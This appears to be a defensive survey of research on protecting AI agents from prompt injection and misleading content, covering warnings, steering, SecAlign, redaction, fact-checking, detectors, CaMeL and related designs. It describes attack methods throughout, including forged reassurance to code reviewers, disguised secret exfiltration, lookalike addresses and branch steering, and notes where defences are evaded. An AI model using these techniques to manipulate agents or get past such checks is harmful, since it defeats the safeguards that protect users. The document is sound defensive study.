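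Some successful attacks are easier to discover than others. If an agent obeys a command to send $5,000 to a stranger, the user has a payment to dispute and the log contains an action nobody requested. If a slanted description leads an agent to buy the worse of two kettles, the log records only that the user asked for a kettle and the agent bought one. The lack of confirmed harm is therefore weaker evidence that slanted claims are harmless than that plain commands are.

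A company could look for this kind of manipulation by rerunning its agent's past decisions with the suspect text removed, much as Cherep and colleagues compared choices with and without an added sentence. It would need to have saved the pages its agent read and to know which passages to suspect.

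## Correcting the model's errors and filtering what it reads

If an agent makes errors in response to known cues, a developer can try to improve the model's judgement with warnings, debiasing and extra training. The developer can also try to keep the cues away from the model by using redaction, fact-checking and detectors to change the material it judges.

### Warning the model

A warning is the easiest defence to implement, because the developer only has to add text to the agent's standing instructions. Bernstein and colleagues tested one on their altered routines, which are well-known pieces of code with a small change that models overlook. The warning included an explanation of the attack, an example of a bug hidden in a familiar routine, and an instruction to check the logic instead of assuming that familiar-looking code is correct. Average accuracy on the altered routines was 16.7% both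 with and without the warning.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse with the warning, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better. Accuracy on unaltered routines rose from 86.3% to 88.8%, so the warning didn't simply confuse the models. It warned that a routine might contain a change but didn't give the location, so the models still had to trace the code correctly to find it. All three models are now old, and the researchers did not test the warning on reasoning models, which got most of the altered routines right without it.

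Warnings had more effect on the forged reassurance that Shahriar and colleagues attached to vulnerable code, but only in some models. The weaker warning was a general instruction to ignore information about the code change. The stronger one named the places where such information appears and said the person submitting the code may have written it. The table shows how often the combined attack made a model approve a vulnerability it had previously caught.

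| Model | No warning | Weaker warning | Stronger warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.9% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 97.2% | 87.0% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 88.7% | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 74.7% | 64.3% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5% | 27.1% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.6% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.8% | 20.9% | 24.6% |

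The stronger warning prevented most of the successful attacks on Gemini and GPT-5.2, but the attack still worked at least 39% of the time on every open model. Attacks on Claude succeeded more often with the stronger warning. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 330 vulnerabilities, in which case successful attacks would have risen from 52 to 81. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, a difference this large would rarely occur by chance (p ≈ 0.005). The study does not explain the increase.

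Even the good results may overstate how much the warnings help. The same researchers found that alarming cues make models flag more code, including safe code, and a warning about dishonest contributors is itself an alarming cue. They tested the warnings only on vulnerable code, so the results can't show whether the warnings made models ignore the forged text or just made them flag more code in general.

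### Asking the question both ways

Debiasing methods try to remove a particular tendency from the model's answers. One way to reduce a framing effect is to make the model consider the opposite wording before it commits itself. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, built a method of this kind to reduce social stereotyping. Suppose a user describes two people, gives no evidence about their habits, and asks which of them is bad with money. The method takes four calls to the model:

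1. The model answers the question as asked.
2. It rewrites the question in the opposite framing, here by asking who is good with money.
3. It compares the two versions and writes a short guideline for answering both fairly and consistently.
4. It revises its first answer in line with the guideline.

The researchers measured the result with a quantity they call framing disparity:

framing disparity = bias under positive wording − bias under negative wording

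A positive bias score means answers follow the stereotype, and a negative score means they go against it. On questions about disability, Llama 3.2 3B scored −13.3 with positive wording and 28.1 with negative wording, a disparity of −41.4. The two scores average only about 7, so reporting only the average would hide most of the problem.

DeFrame reduced framing disparity by an average of 92% and the bias score by 93% on a benchmark of stereotype questions, across eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Simpler methods, such as telling the model to treat everyone equally, often lowered average bias but left a gap between the two wordings.

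Much of the improvement may come from having the model revise its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the disparity on disability questions was 12.3 points with no debiasing, 2.1 when the model only revised its answer, and 0.2 with the full method. On race questions, revision alone reduced the disparity from 6.0 to 1.0, and the full method reduced it to 0.8. On gender questions, revision alone increased the disparity, while the full method reduced it from 3.9 to 2.5.

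The correct answer to all these stereotype questions was that the information given was not enough to decide. A model that had only become more reluctant to answer would also have scored well. An agent choosing a supplier can't always decline to choose, so the results may not apply to its work.

The main experiments did not include an attacker, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial prompts might get around the method. Rewording also can't expose a false figure. It would help an agent see that "90% on time" and "10% late" describe the same supplier, but if the true figure is 60% on time, both descriptions are false and still agree with each other.

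### Changing the model's internal activity

*CogBias*, by Huang and colleagues, first tested instructions that told models to disregard a bias, and then a more direct intervention. The instructions worked well against the habit of choosing whichever option comes first, raising a measure of independence from position by 40.5 points. On judgement problems, which included anchoring, accuracy fell by 4.4 points. The instructions barely changed how much the order of two items influenced a comparison between them.

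The researchers then looked for the biases in the activity of two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. A model represents text at each layer of its network as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. They gave each model many pairs of prompts and averaged the difference between the points:

v = average activity with prompts that encourage the bias − average activity with prompts that discourage it

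The resulting direction, v, is supposed to represent the bias. To weaken it, they subtracted a multiple of v from the model's activity h while it was answering:

h′ = h − αv

The number α sets the strength of the intervention, which researchers call activation steering.

The researchers needed two attempts to find a meaningful direction. In the first, only one prompt in each pair contained an instruction against bias. A simple classifier could tell the model's activity on the two prompts apart more than 99% of the time, but it was mainly detecting whether the instruction was there. The researchers then gave both prompts nearly identical text, one saying that a mental shortcut was reliable and the other that it was not. The classifier still succeeded 97.8% of the time, but it may have been detecting the model's response to that advice, which is not necessarily the same as the bias.

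Steering reduced the bias score by 26–32%. These are the results from the best settings in a search over 31 strengths and three layers for each model, with 100 questions per type of bias, so they may be somewhat optimistic. Llama lost less than one percentage point on 25 tests of general ability, but Qwen lost 19.0 points when the steering targeted judgement biases, which is a large loss given that steering only partly corrected the bias.

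Steering in random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did better by only 1.6%, which casts doubt on the explanation. A direction learned from one type of bias worked about as well on the others. Huang and colleagues conclude that the directions capture something broad about bias. Almost any large enough disturbance may instead make a model less responsive to these cues, which would also help explain Qwen's loss of ability.

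The main experiments used fixed benchmark questions, with nobody trying to defeat the steering. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies that rent a commercial model generally don't have.

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Developers can also train a model to treat instructions in outside text as information rather than orders. SecAlign (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) does this with preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

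A training example might begin with a request to summarise a restaurant review. The developer inserts an unrelated instruction into the review, then supplies two answers. The preferred answer summarises the review, and the rejected one obeys the inserted instruction. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one by reducing this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β(G − B))

Here G is how much the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen since training began, and B is the same change for the rejected answer. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the difference between G and B affects the loss. G and B both start at zero, so the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as training makes the summary more likely relative to the planted instruction. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only good answers, while this method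 also trains the model to avoid a specific mistake.

This training does not teach a model which claims it should believe, so it does little against an attack by content. Instructions that resemble a normal part of the task may also be harder to recognise than the unrelated ones in the example.

Newer commercial models seem to resist planted instructions better than older ones, judging by the *INFUSE* results and the reruns of competition attacks described earlier. Neither comparison isolates the effect of security training, because the newer models also differ in many other ways.

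Developers usually publish their own robustness figures in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could revise a failed text, and whether filters outside the model were on. The *BrowseSafe++* tests described earlier showed that the first two can greatly change the result.

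Training might also reduce the errors of judgement themselves. Shahriar and colleagues suggest training code reviewers to give the same verdict regardless of the surrounding text, but they have not tested this. Bernstein and colleagues doubt that removing repeated routines from the training data would prevent errors on familiar code, because programmers can write the same routine in many ways and a filter would have to recognise them all. Models also need to learn common routines to be useful.

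### Removing the text that carries the cue

When a cue is in text the agent doesn't need, the software can delete that text before the model reads it. Alexopoulos and colleagues tried this on the 32 dangerous code changes that their attacks had got past Claude Code and CodeRabbit. They removed the contributor's description of the change, the commit message (a short note saved with the code) and the comments in the code. The table shows how many of the 33 changes in the study each tool still accepted.

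| Text removed before review | Claude Code, out of 17 | CodeRabbit, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and comments | 1 | 4 |
| Description, commit message and comments | 1 | 3 |

The second row includes three cases in which the reviewer's verdict was unclear. Removing all three kinds of text restored detection in all 28 cases where the attack had changed the outcome. The four changes that still passed were the ones the tools had accepted without any persuasion.

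Partial redaction worked much less well for CodeRabbit. Most of the attacks still succeeded after the description was removed, and in two cases either the commit message or the comments alone were enough for the attack to succeed. Comments can also mislead a reviewer when it runs its own checks. CodeRabbit sometimes searches the code for signs of a safeguard, and in one case it found them in a comment written by the attacker, although the code that ran was still vulnerable.

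Redaction also removes honest contributors' explanations of what they meant to do, which isn't always obvious from the code. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested redaction only on successful attacks, so nobody knows how many good changes a reviewer would misunderstand without the explanation. A project could limit the loss by hiding the text only during the security check and showing it to whoever reviews the rest. The researchers also suggest switching off automated security review for contributors the project has no reason to trust, because an approval may give false confidence.

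Redaction can't help when the misleading cue is part of what the agent has to judge. Deleting comments doesn't stop a model from misreading a familiar routine with one altered line, and replacing every name in such routines with random characters barely improved the models' accuracy. The reviewer could instead run the code or use symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what a program can do along each possible path. Bernstein and colleagues consider both too slow and costly to apply to everything a model reads. That objection is reasonable for a tool that scans millions of files, but weaker for a project that receives a few important changes a day.

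### Fact-checking what the agent retrieves

An agent that compares products can't delete the product descriptions, but it can check them. Schlichtkrull proposes that agents borrow the methods of automated fact-checking, a field of research that tries to reproduce the work of professional fact-checkers. The process has five steps, shown here with the airline that promises to refund most of the fare:

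1. The agent decides which claims are worth checking. The refund matters because the purchase depends on it.
2. It searches for evidence from elsewhere, such as reports from past customers or an existing fact-check.
3. It investigates the source by finding out who runs the site and whether they have a record of honesty.
4. It weighs the evidence and decides whether to believe the claim, with a rule for what to do when the evidence is missing or contradictory.
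5. It tells the user what it decided and why.

To estimate how much this could help, Schlichtkrull returned to the 60 misleading documents that models had been asked to include in or leave out of a summary. He gave the models a sentence refuting the document, a critical assessment of its source, or both. These are the average results for all 19 models:

| Information given to the model | Misleading documents included |
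|---|---|
| Document only | 88.6% |
| With a refutation | 39.0% |
| With a warning about the source | 15.0% |
| With both | 4.7% |

The source warning helped more than the refutation, perhaps because it gave a reason to distrust the whole document. Larger models did not make better use of the information. With only a refutation, Llama 3.1 8B included 3.3% of the documents, while the 405B version included 20.0%. Cohere's Command R+ still included 31.7% when it had both the warning and the refutation.

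These figures measure how models respond when someone else supplies a correct check. A working system would have to find the evidence itself, and Schlichtkrull reports that the best fact-checking systems correctly verify only 60–65% of real claims. If the agent received a correct refutation for that share of the documents and nothing for the rest, the averages imply that it would still include about 56–59% of the documents overall. The true figure could be higher, because a faulty check might endorse a false claim.

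The test also contained no honest documents, so it can't measure how often checking would lead an agent to reject something true. Some kinds of fraud can also be hard to catch by checking. Fake charities appear soon after a disaster, when donors want to act quickly and reliable evidence may not exist yet. A swindler may build a good reputation before stealing anything. Attackers can also plant false material in the sources the checker consults. For these reasons, Schlichtkrull advises caution about letting agents make payments, even when they check facts.

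### Detecting injected text

A detector is a separate program that checks incoming text before the agent acts on it. Some detectors are small classifiers trained on examples of clean and poisoned text, and others are general language models asked to look for instructions that don't belong. When a detector finds something suspicious, the software can delete the passage, block the page or ask the user what to do.

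Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found explicit injections on about one in 87,000 websites. A detector that caught every one of them and wrongly flagged only one clean site in 1,000 would still flag about 87 clean sites for each poisoned one. Users who saw so many false alarms might start to ignore them. False alarms would make up a smaller share of alerts in an inbox or code project that attackers target often. Raising the detector's alert threshold would also reduce false alarms, but would let more attacks through.

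Detectors that look for commands also miss attacks that use misleading content instead. If the detector is itself a language model, it has to read the attacker's text and may make the same errors as the agent.

### Attackers who know the defence

In the tests of warnings, debiasing, redaction and fact-checking described above, attackers could not adjust to the defence. Bernstein and colleagues reused the same altered routines after adding their warning, and Shahriar and colleagues reused the same forged text. The attackers who beat the code reviewers had refined their arguments against reviewers that could read them, not against reviewers shown redacted text.

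This makes the failures more informative than the successes. An attacker has no need to adapt if a warning fails to stop an attack designed without it in mind. A defence that stops a fixed attack may still fail once the attacker can study it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), stronger adaptive attacks bypassed published defences against prompt injections and against jailbreaks, which get a model to break its rules.

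Attackers who adapt would probably weaken some of these defences more than others. They can keep rewording a text until a warned model or a detector accepts it. But rewording doesn't help against full redaction, because the model never reads the deleted text. Attackers would have to influence the model some other way, such as through the code itself.

### Why correcting one error may leave another

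A model that resists one cue may be highly susceptible to another. In Shahriar and colleagues' simulated attacks, forged information about the author made Mistral Small 3 miss 4% of the vulnerabilities it had previously caught, while reassuring wording about the purpose of the review made it miss 50%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 6% and 32%. Commercial models were generally much better than open ones at ignoring the author's reputation, but their advantage was smaller for the other cues.

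Different cues can also hide the same vulnerability. In GPT-5.2, the reassuring wording alone hid 95.7% of the vulnerabilities that the author cue had hidden, and 92.1% of those hidden by forged results from earlier checks. Even if this model had been unaffected by the author cue, an attacker who could also write about the purpose of the review could still have hidden almost all of the vulnerabilities which that cue had hidden.

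An average over several tendencies can hide this problem. If each of three cues misleads an agent 30% of the time, a correction that eliminates one of these errors lowers the average to 20%. But an attacker who knows about the correction will use another cue and still succeed 30% of the time.

Correcting one error can increase another. In *CogBias*, instructions against bias reduced the preference for the first option but lowered accuracy on judgement problems. A developer who tested only the order of options would have seen a large improvement. The steering experiment is a partial exception. Steering with directions learned from one bias also reduced others, but random directions did nearly as well, and Qwen's performance suffered badly.

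Removing text avoids some of this difficulty because the developer doesn't need to know which tendency an attacker will exploit. Redaction defeated invented proofs, false explanations and reassuring comments because they all reached the reviewer through the same three kinds of text. Redaction is much harder to apply to a web page that the user has asked the agent to read.

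## Limiting what the agent can do

A hostile web page may give an agent a false belief, but the agent can act on that belief only through its tools. Action constraints limit what it can do with them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets a strict goal that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must be unable to trigger a harmful action. Constraints that come closer to this goal tend to block more legitimate work.

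### Fewer tools and permissions

The simplest constraint is to withhold tools. An agent that only summarises mail doesn't need to send any, and without a sending tool it can't obey a planted instruction to forward the inbox. Developers can also narrow a tool, for example by letting the agent read a calendar but not change it.

Choosing tools by hand suits an agent with one job, but researchers have automated the choice for general-purpose agents. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences in *AgentDyn*, including Tool Filter, which picks the tools that the user's request seems to need and disables the rest before the agent starts work. Progent uses a language model to write rules for individual tool calls and update them during the task.

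In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking and travel tasks with 629 attack cases. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 11.5%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 78.2% of its tasks with Progent and 82.7% with no defence.

Withholding tools can't help when the attacker needs the same tool as the user. An agent that pays bills needs a payment tool, and an attacker can send it a bill that lists the attacker's own account. Security engineers call an agent tricked in this way a confused deputy, because it uses its legitimate authority on the attacker's behalf.

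Rules about tools also cover only the tools the developer has declared. Hempel and colleagues point out that a coding agent can write and run a script, which may then open files or contact websites without another tool call for the harness to check. Controlling the script requires a sandbox, an isolated environment where every file change and network request must pass a check.

### A secret and a hostile page

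The made-up secret from Rahman and Kim's tests is a convenient example for comparing designs. An agent holds the secret, and its user asks for a summary of a web page that an attacker wrote. The page presents the secret as a value that a routine request needs.

In an unrestricted design, one model receives the request, the secret and the page as a single text. If the model accepts the page's description, it writes a call that sends the secret to the attacker's address, and the harness executes the call. On Llama 3.1 8B, the model Rahman and Kim used to compare defences, the reworded pages succeeded in 21.2% of trials.

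With a destination allow-list, the harness executes a call only if its address is on a list of approved destinations. A page can still deceive the model into writing a call to another address, but the harness will refuse to execute it. The address must match exactly, so the harness also rejects lookalikes, which GPT-4o had accepted in 40% of trials on one page and 70% on another.

The list of approved addresses prevents all leaks to other addresses by design, so no experiment is needed to show this. The agent can still reveal the secret in its reply or post it on an approved site where strangers can read it.

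A filter that searches outgoing data for the secret is much weaker, because it has to recognise the secret to block it. Rahman and Kim tested GPT-4o with pages that contained requests to send the secret, usually in a disguised form. A filter that searched for the exact string reduced leaks only from 56.7% to 50.0%. An improved filter that could undo all the disguises in that test stopped every leak, but a disguise it was not built to undo then got through in all 20 trials.

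A planner/reader split divides the work between two models. The planner receives the user's request and the secret but never sees the page. It has the software fetch the page, pass it to the reader and show the user the result. The reader sees the page but has neither the secret nor any tools, so it can't disclose the secret even if the page persuades it to try.

With this design, Llama 3.1 8B leaked nothing in 80 trials of the reworded pages. Rahman and Kim do mention one slip by the planner in 100 runs, since the split doesn't prevent the planner's own mistakes. The summaries remained useful in nine of ten runs on harmless pages, but with so few runs the 95% interval runs from 60% to 98%. Summarising is also a favourable case because the plan is the same whatever the page contains, though the page can still make the summary false.

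### Why the planner needs more than isolation

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, proposed the planner/reader split in 2023. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers later found in it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document at the address in the meeting notes. The planner has the reader find the address and the software send the document there. If an attacker has edited the notes, the reader may return the attacker's address. The planner never receives the address, so it can't stop the software from sending the document to the attacker.

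The attacker in this example changes a value that one of the actions uses, but not the sequence of actions. Preventing this requires software that tracks where each value came from.

### CaMeL step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such a record into CaMeL, which they introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, set out how its parts fit together. In an example from Willison, the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting:

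1. The planner reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language, with steps to fetch the email, have the reader extract Bob's address, and send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches tags that record its source and who may read it.
3. The reader, which has no tools, extracts the address. The program accepts only something in the form of an email address, so the reader can't pass on a paragraph of instructions. It can still return the wrong address.
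4. The interpreter stores the address, which inherits the email's tags. The planner's program refers to it by name, and the planner never sees the address itself.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that someone wrote in advance. The policy examines the tool, the values and their tags. In this case it allows the message only if the recipient is trusted. If Bob's address is already on the user's trusted list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can refuse or ask the user.

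The inheritance in step 4 follows a simple rule. If the program computes a value *z* from *x* and *y*, then:

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

A value that depends even partly on a hostile email therefore keeps the email's tag through every later step. A secret also keeps its tag when disguised, which solves the problem that defeated Rahman and Kim's filters.

This works because the interpreter can track each step of the program. An ordinary agent passes everything through one model, and nobody can tell which part of the input produced which part of the output. The software could tag every output with everything the model has read, but Hempel and colleagues note that almost every action after the first untrusted page would then need a separate decision.

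CaMeL controls where information goes and which values can trigger an action, but it can't check whether a claim is true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant whose plan is to email the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar can't add a recipient to that plan, but it can rewrite the message the boss receives.

### Security and utility on AgentDojo

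Li, Wen and colleagues describe CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo as near-zero attack success with high utility. Hempel and colleagues later ran CaMeL once with each of three models, which confirmed the security but showed much lower utility:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL | Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | Tasks completed without an attack, CaMeL |
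|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 26.5% |

Having to set the plan in advance explains little of this loss. Li, Wen and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan because of something it reads, so those tasks can account for at most 6 of the 45 points that GPT-4.1 lost.

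A likelier cause is that nobody was there to approve the actions CaMeL blocked. Hempel and colleagues ran every defence without human help, so a request that a user might have approved counted as a failure. Their own system, KAIROS, completed 42.7% of the tasks when they set it to refuse every action its policy didn't allow, which is close to CaMeL's 38.0%. The systems differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but CaMeL would probably complete more tasks with a user there to answer its approval requests.

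CaMeL reduces task completion less when attacks are common, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions often abandons its user's task. Under attack, GPT-4.1 completed 59.8% of its tasks without a defence and 40.7% with CaMeL. Llama 3.3 70B completed slightly more with CaMeL (26.0%) than without it (24.6%). CaMeL also uses about 2.8 times as much input text and produces about 2.7 times as much output as an ordinary agent, according to its developers' figures.

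### Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads

A fixed plan is difficult to use when the agent has to follow outside instructions that it can't predict. When the agent shops online, for example, a checkout page may tell it to log in first, and the shop may then email a one-time code.

Li, Wen and colleagues built their AgentDyn benchmark from 60 tasks that require replanning, drawn from shopping, software projects and daily life. CaMeL blocked every attack but completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Because the benchmark includes only tasks of this kind, the result shows a limit of CaMeL's design but doesn't predict how well CaMeL would handle a typical user's mix of work.

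More flexible constraints also made the agent complete far fewer tasks. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks with no defence, 8.3% with Tool Filter and 6.7% with Progent. Tool Filter disabled tools that looked irrelevant at the start but turned out to be necessary. Progent's mistakes about permissions accumulated until it blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT starts with a plan but has a checker that can approve departures from it. It did better, completing 30.0% of the tasks and allowing 0.8% of attacks.

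KAIROS tries to recover this utility by postponing doubtful decisions. Suppose a setup guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many projects use such scripts, but this one may be malicious. KAIROS lets the agent install it in a temporary, sandboxed copy of the project and carry on working. If the script later tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks it, and a separate language model reviews the record and discards the script before anything has left the sandbox.

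On AgentDyn's tasks, KAIROS reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 37.8% to 1.7%. Without an attack, GPT-4o with KAIROS completed 51.7% of the tasks, almost as many as without a defence. Under attack, KAIROS lowered the share of tasks completed from 55.5% to 37.1%, because later steps sometimes needed the result of an action that KAIROS was still holding.

The reviewing model reads untrusted text, so an attacker can try to persuade it. In a separate test on GPT-4o-mini, attackers who could revise their text succeeded in 8.8% of cases against the defended agent, compared with 52.4% against an undefended one. The successful attacks came when the user had told the agent to do what a document said, and the reviewer treated the document's instructions as the user's own. These attackers could see only whether each attempt had worked. An attacker who knew more about the reviewer might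 do better.

### Agents that operate a screen

Computer-use agents normally look at the screen before each click, but the agent in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) follows a plan written in advance. Its planner writes a program with branches for the situations it can foresee, such as a cookie banner covering the page. While the program runs, a vision model with no control over the plan describes the screen, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo.

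Foerster and colleagues report that this design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks. The agent completed 62 of 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. A task counted as completed if any of five plans worked. With one plan each, the agent completed 31 of the 109 tasks, or 28%. Few users could run a task five times and keep only the best outcome, since a failed attempt may already have changed their files.

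Attackers can also deceive an agent built this way. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan already contained a branch for closing cookie banners, so the vision model located the fake one and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. They call this *branch steering*. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because the same click may close a banner or delete a file. The researchers checked the vision model's answers against the page's code and against a second model, but attacks got past both checks.

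*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to systems of several agents. It reports that protecting each agent separately reduced utility substantially, and that extending the protection across the group generally caused a smaller additional loss.

CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before any of it runs. A company might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after hours of work. CaMeLoT models every path the plan could take, looks for paths that break the rule, and sends any it finds back to the planner for repair. It handles loops approximately, so it may reject some safe plans.

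### Building narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable security with current language models. They recommend building agents for particular jobs and describe six designs, which developers can combine:

| Design | How it limits the agent | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, but the agent can't react to them either |
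| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | The values in those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | A planner/reader split | The values that the reader extracts |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | The content that the program handles |
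| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The action that the model chose before the deletion |

The map-reduce design suits jobs with many documents. Suppose an agent has to find the month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. One model reads each file and may answer only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file included, but could do the same with a fake invoice. The file can't make the agent send other documents or change the recipient.

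A résumé screener could work the same way. Hidden text in one application could no longer affect how the agent reads the others, though it might still raise that applicant's own score.

### Writing the policies

Allow-lists and CaMeL both need someone to decide in advance what the agent may do. A company whose agent sends invoices to three departments can list three addresses. But a research assistant has to visit sites nobody anticipated, and an agent that answers customers has to write to strangers. A short list blocks such work, and lengthening it gives the attacker more places to receive stolen data. Rahman and Kim note that an allow-list suits agents with a fixed set of destinations, but they did not measure how common such agents are.

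Policies also have to be updated as people change jobs and companies change suppliers. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that relies on ordinary users to think through security policies, because he finds it hard himself.

Keeping sensitive data away from the agent reduces what a bad policy can expose. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system in which an agent handling an invoice receives a reference number and a short summary, while the invoice stays in separate storage. When the agent asks to send the invoice to a manager, a policy checks the whole request, including the recipient. A separate program then confirms that the request hasn't changed since approval, replaces the reference with the real invoice and sends it.

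On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, this cut attack success from 31.5% to 0.6%, but it also lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 70.1% to 60.8%. Ma and Schmid acknowledge that the summary reveals some information by design, and that an overly broad policy can still allow the wrong recipient.

### Asking a person

When no policy determines whether an action is allowed, the software can ask the user to approve it. This is still a constraint outside the model, but it relies on the user's attention. Willison and Beurer-Kellner et al. both warn that people who receive too many requests may start approving unsafe ones.

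*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people notice that an agent is working for someone else. The researchers gave 303 participants realistic jobs, such as choosing a candidate or answering email, with the help of an agent the researchers had compromised. Each participant did three of nine jobs under one of three kinds of warning. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual and, if so, what.

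When people saw a single notice at the start, 8.6% suspected a problem and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. A reminder beside every answer raised the share who suspected a problem to 20.0%. An alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious raised it to 25.0%, and 17.2% identified the attack. Technical expertise didn't help, since with the single notice 6.8% of the technical professionals suspected a problem, compared with 9.6% of the others.

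Interruptions helped most when the user could check the result easily. For a cover letter, the share of participants who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% with the notice to 40% with the alert. For a travel plan, where checking meant comparing several options, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. The alerts also reassured some participants, who took them as a sign of a well-protected system. Participants who missed the attack often said they trusted the agent more afterwards.

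The study measured what people noticed, not whether they would have approved a particular action. Users might respond better to a specific prompt, such as one asking whether to send a named file to an unfamiliar address, than to a general warning. They might also do worse after answering many prompts in a day. The paper gives inconsistent group sizes, with about 100 people per warning in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, so its comparison of the warnings is less reliable than its finding that most people missed the attacks.

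Approval also works only if the software requests it when it is needed. If hidden text in a résumé improves a candidate's ranking, the agent takes no unusual action to trigger a request, and the user sees only the recommendation they asked for.

### Use in products

Simple limits seem to have spread further than planner/reader designs by late 2026, although companies disclose too little for outsiders to measure this. Hempel and colleagues wrote in October that developers increasingly run agents in sandboxes and virtual machines. OpenAI's separate check on data leaving ChatGPT is another simple limit, though Rahman and Kim's test of the product couldn't show whether this check or something else protected their secret.

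The CaMeL extensions described here are research prototypes, and customers can't easily add such a design to a product they have bought. CaMeL replaces the harness that runs the agent, and in a closed product the maker controls that harness. A sandbox like the one in KAIROS goes around an unmodified agent, so a customer could install it without the maker's help. But the security results for KAIROS come from benchmarks with simulated tools, where each action arrives with a name and labelled arguments. On a real computer the sandbox would receive only file operations and network requests, so it would have to refer more decisions to the reviewing model.

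## Tests that compare correcting the model with limiting its actions

Two studies each tested both kinds of defence against the same attack, and constraints did far better in one study than in the other. In Rahman and Kim's tests, constraints stopped every leak of a secret, while most attempts to correct the model still allowed many. When Zang and colleagues attacked agents' plans, the strongest existing constraint let about half of the attacks through. The most likely reason for the difference is that leaking the secret requires an action the agent should never take, whereas the attacks on plans require only a wrong decision about something the agent is supposed to decide.

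### Five set-ups and one secret

Rahman and Kim built a tool-using agent on Llama 3.1 8B, gave it the made-up secret and tested five versions against their reworded pages. The first version received the policy, the task and the page as one text. The second received the page through a separate channel for untrusted input, but its model had not been trained to treat that channel differently. The third used SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to ignore planted instructions. The fourth had a destination allow-list, and the fifth had a planner/reader split.

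| Version | Reworded attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 21.2% |
| Separate channels | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% |
| Destination allow-list | 0% |
| Planner/reader split | 0% |

The first three rates correspond to 17, 31 and 26 leaks in 80 trials. They don't establish that separate channels and SecAlign make an agent less safe, and Rahman and Kim sensibly advise against ranking the three. Their reason is wrong, though. They write that the 17.6-point spread is within the 13-point swing they saw between two identical runs on GPT-4o. But 17.6 is more than 13, and those two runs differed by 13 leaks out of 160, which is only 8 points.

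A better reason to doubt the difference between 17 and 31 leaks is that the trials reuse the same eight pages. The difference would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.025) if all 80 trials were independent. But each page tends to work either nearly every time or hardly ever, so two pages that happened to suit one version could account for all 14 extra leaks. It is safer to conclude that neither separate channels nor SecAlign came close to stopping the attack.

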